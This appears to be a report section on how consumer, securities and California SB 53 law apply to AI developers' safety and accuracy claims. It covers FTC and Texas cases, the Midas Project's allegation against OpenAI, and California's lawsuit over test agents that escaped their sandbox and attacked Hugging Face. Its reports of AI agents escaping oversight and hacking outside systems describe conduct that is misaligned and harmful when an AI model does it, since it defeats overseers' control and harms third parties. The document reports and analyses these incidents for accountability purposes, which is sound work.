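In April 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, whose software was supposed to detect AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the model was built for academic writing and that independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than guessing if half the texts were AI-written. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for such claims.

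The FTC's approach can change with its leadership. In December 2025, the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The Workado case shows that the FTC was still willing to act on a false numerical claim.

States can bring similar cases. Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for doctors. At least four major hospitals in the state were using it.

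According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact, and in a patient's record it could lead to the wrong treatment.

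To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million, so it had enough to sample, but comparing 300,000 of them with the patients' records would have taken about 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

The Texas attorney general called Pieces' stated error rates "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate,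 so hospitals learned that the stated figure was doubtful without learning the correct one.

### When the claim reaches investors

Securities law covers statements that customers may never read. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, a company is liable if it knowingly or recklessly misstates a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. It is also liable if omitting a fact makes its other statements misleading. The rule applies to private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. The standard for a prospectus is stricter, because investors can recover losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic took on that liability with its share sale.

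The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone is usually not fraud under Rule 10b-5. A developer that says nothing about a failed test may therefore avoid liability, but it may be liable if it advertises a similar test that succeeded without mentioning the failure.

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, "We believe the risk is low" could be misleading if the company didn't disclose that it had run no serious tests, or that its own experts had told it the opposite.

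A 1995 law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. A company risks liability if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when it allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. A developer that warned investors its agents "could" escape a test environment, after some already had, would run the same risk.

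The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over exaggerated AI claims. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. That April, it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers did so by hand.

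All of these cases concerned what a product could do. The Evolv case comes closer to a safety claim, and StateScoop reported that the SEC investigated the company alongside the FTC. Officials can check a claim of automation against payroll records, but they would find it much harder to show that a developer had understated the chance of a catastrophe.

### California's ban on misleading statements

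California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks.

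A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest statement based on a careless test would meet only the first condition. Legislators added this exemption while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to the National Law Review.

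The law also leaves developers to write their own frameworks. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic has said the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Separating the two lets the company experiment with stricter rules, but it also means that breaking those rules does not in itself violate SB 53.

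### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The group alleged that this level required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

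OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, a reading it had explained in the system card. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

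Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That would have been easy, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

The allegation that OpenAI did not follow its framework is stronger than the allegation that it lied, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. The dispute also shows how much the wording of the rule matters. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests for whether it applied.

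The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, though it had sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

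California's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the assurances were misleading.

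### Which claims are exposed

These laws reach specific statements about the present or past much more easily than broad assurances or predictions.

| Example of a claim | Laws that could apply | How hard it would be to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 99% of attacks" | Consumer law; a competitor's false-advertising suit | Fairly easy, if the company kept its test records |
| "We monitor every test" | Consumer law; SB 53, if it concerns catastrophic risk | Fairly easy with access to logs |
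| "We followed our safety framework" | SB 53 | Depends on how precisely the company wrote the framework |
| "We believe catastrophic risk is low" | SB 53; securities law, if investors rely on it | Hard, unless internal evidence contradicts it |
| "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" | Consumer or securities law | Hard, unless the company never meant it or kept advertising it after a change of plan |
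| "Safety is at the heart of what we do" | Usually none | Almost impossible |

A developer that reports selectively, for example by running 20 tests and publishing only the one it passed, could be liable for a misleading omission. But if it published nothing, consumers would usually have no complaint under consumer law.

This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company's lawyers may prefer "industry-leading safeguards" to a failure rate that the FTC could check. The Pieces settlement partly addresses this problem by letting the company keep using numbers if it explains or substantiates them. Buyers can do more by rejecting claims that don't include a number.

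### Why cases are hard to bring

Even a precise claim is difficult to challenge when the developer holds the evidence. California's attorney general has subpoena powers that no outside evaluator has, yet the state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state still wants details of all the incidents.

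SB 53 did not bring those details out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed such escapes. The others may have had none or may not have disclosed them, and a law that punishes false statements gives them little reason to report any.

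In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve documents on the incident, earlier warnings and any staff concerns about safeguards, and warned that destroying them could lead to court sanctions. The FTC was also investigating, and in October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC later demanded that Anthropic executives testify. None of this establishes that either company broke the law.

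Harm can also come too late for a lawsuit. Investors must generally sue over a prospectus within three years of the share sale, and over other securities fraud within five years of the violation. If a developer understated a risk and that risk caused a disaster more than five years later, its investors could no longer bring either suit. Officials can act earlier by challenging the evidence behind a safety claim, but only if they know the evidence is weak.

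### Employees and outside researchers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a test failed or that a manager changed its threshold. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. An earlier draft also protected contractors, who do some of the testing, but legislators removed them. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

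These protections are weaker for someone who goes to an outside evaluator instead. Employees might reasonably wonder which conversations the law protects after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom was METR's contact at the company.

The SEC offers a stronger incentive. If a whistleblower's information leads to sanctions above $1 million, the agency pays the person 10% to 30% of the money collected. It also bars companies from stopping people who want to report to it. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's employment agreements broke this rule. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure agreements. But the SEC programme helps only if the problem breaks securities law. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025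 would protect people, including contractors, who report AI dangers more generally.

Outside researchers may break a model's terms of service by testing its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or even facing legal action. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws, and more than 350 researchers and advocates have signed a letter asking AI developers to do the same.

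Developers can object that an attacker could pose as a researcher, so a safe harbour could exclude anyone who harms users and require researchers to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Even with those limits, it would let more people check claims about products on sale. Outside researchers still could not have checked the assurances at issue in California's lawsuit, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model in a test environment that only OpenAI's staff could see.
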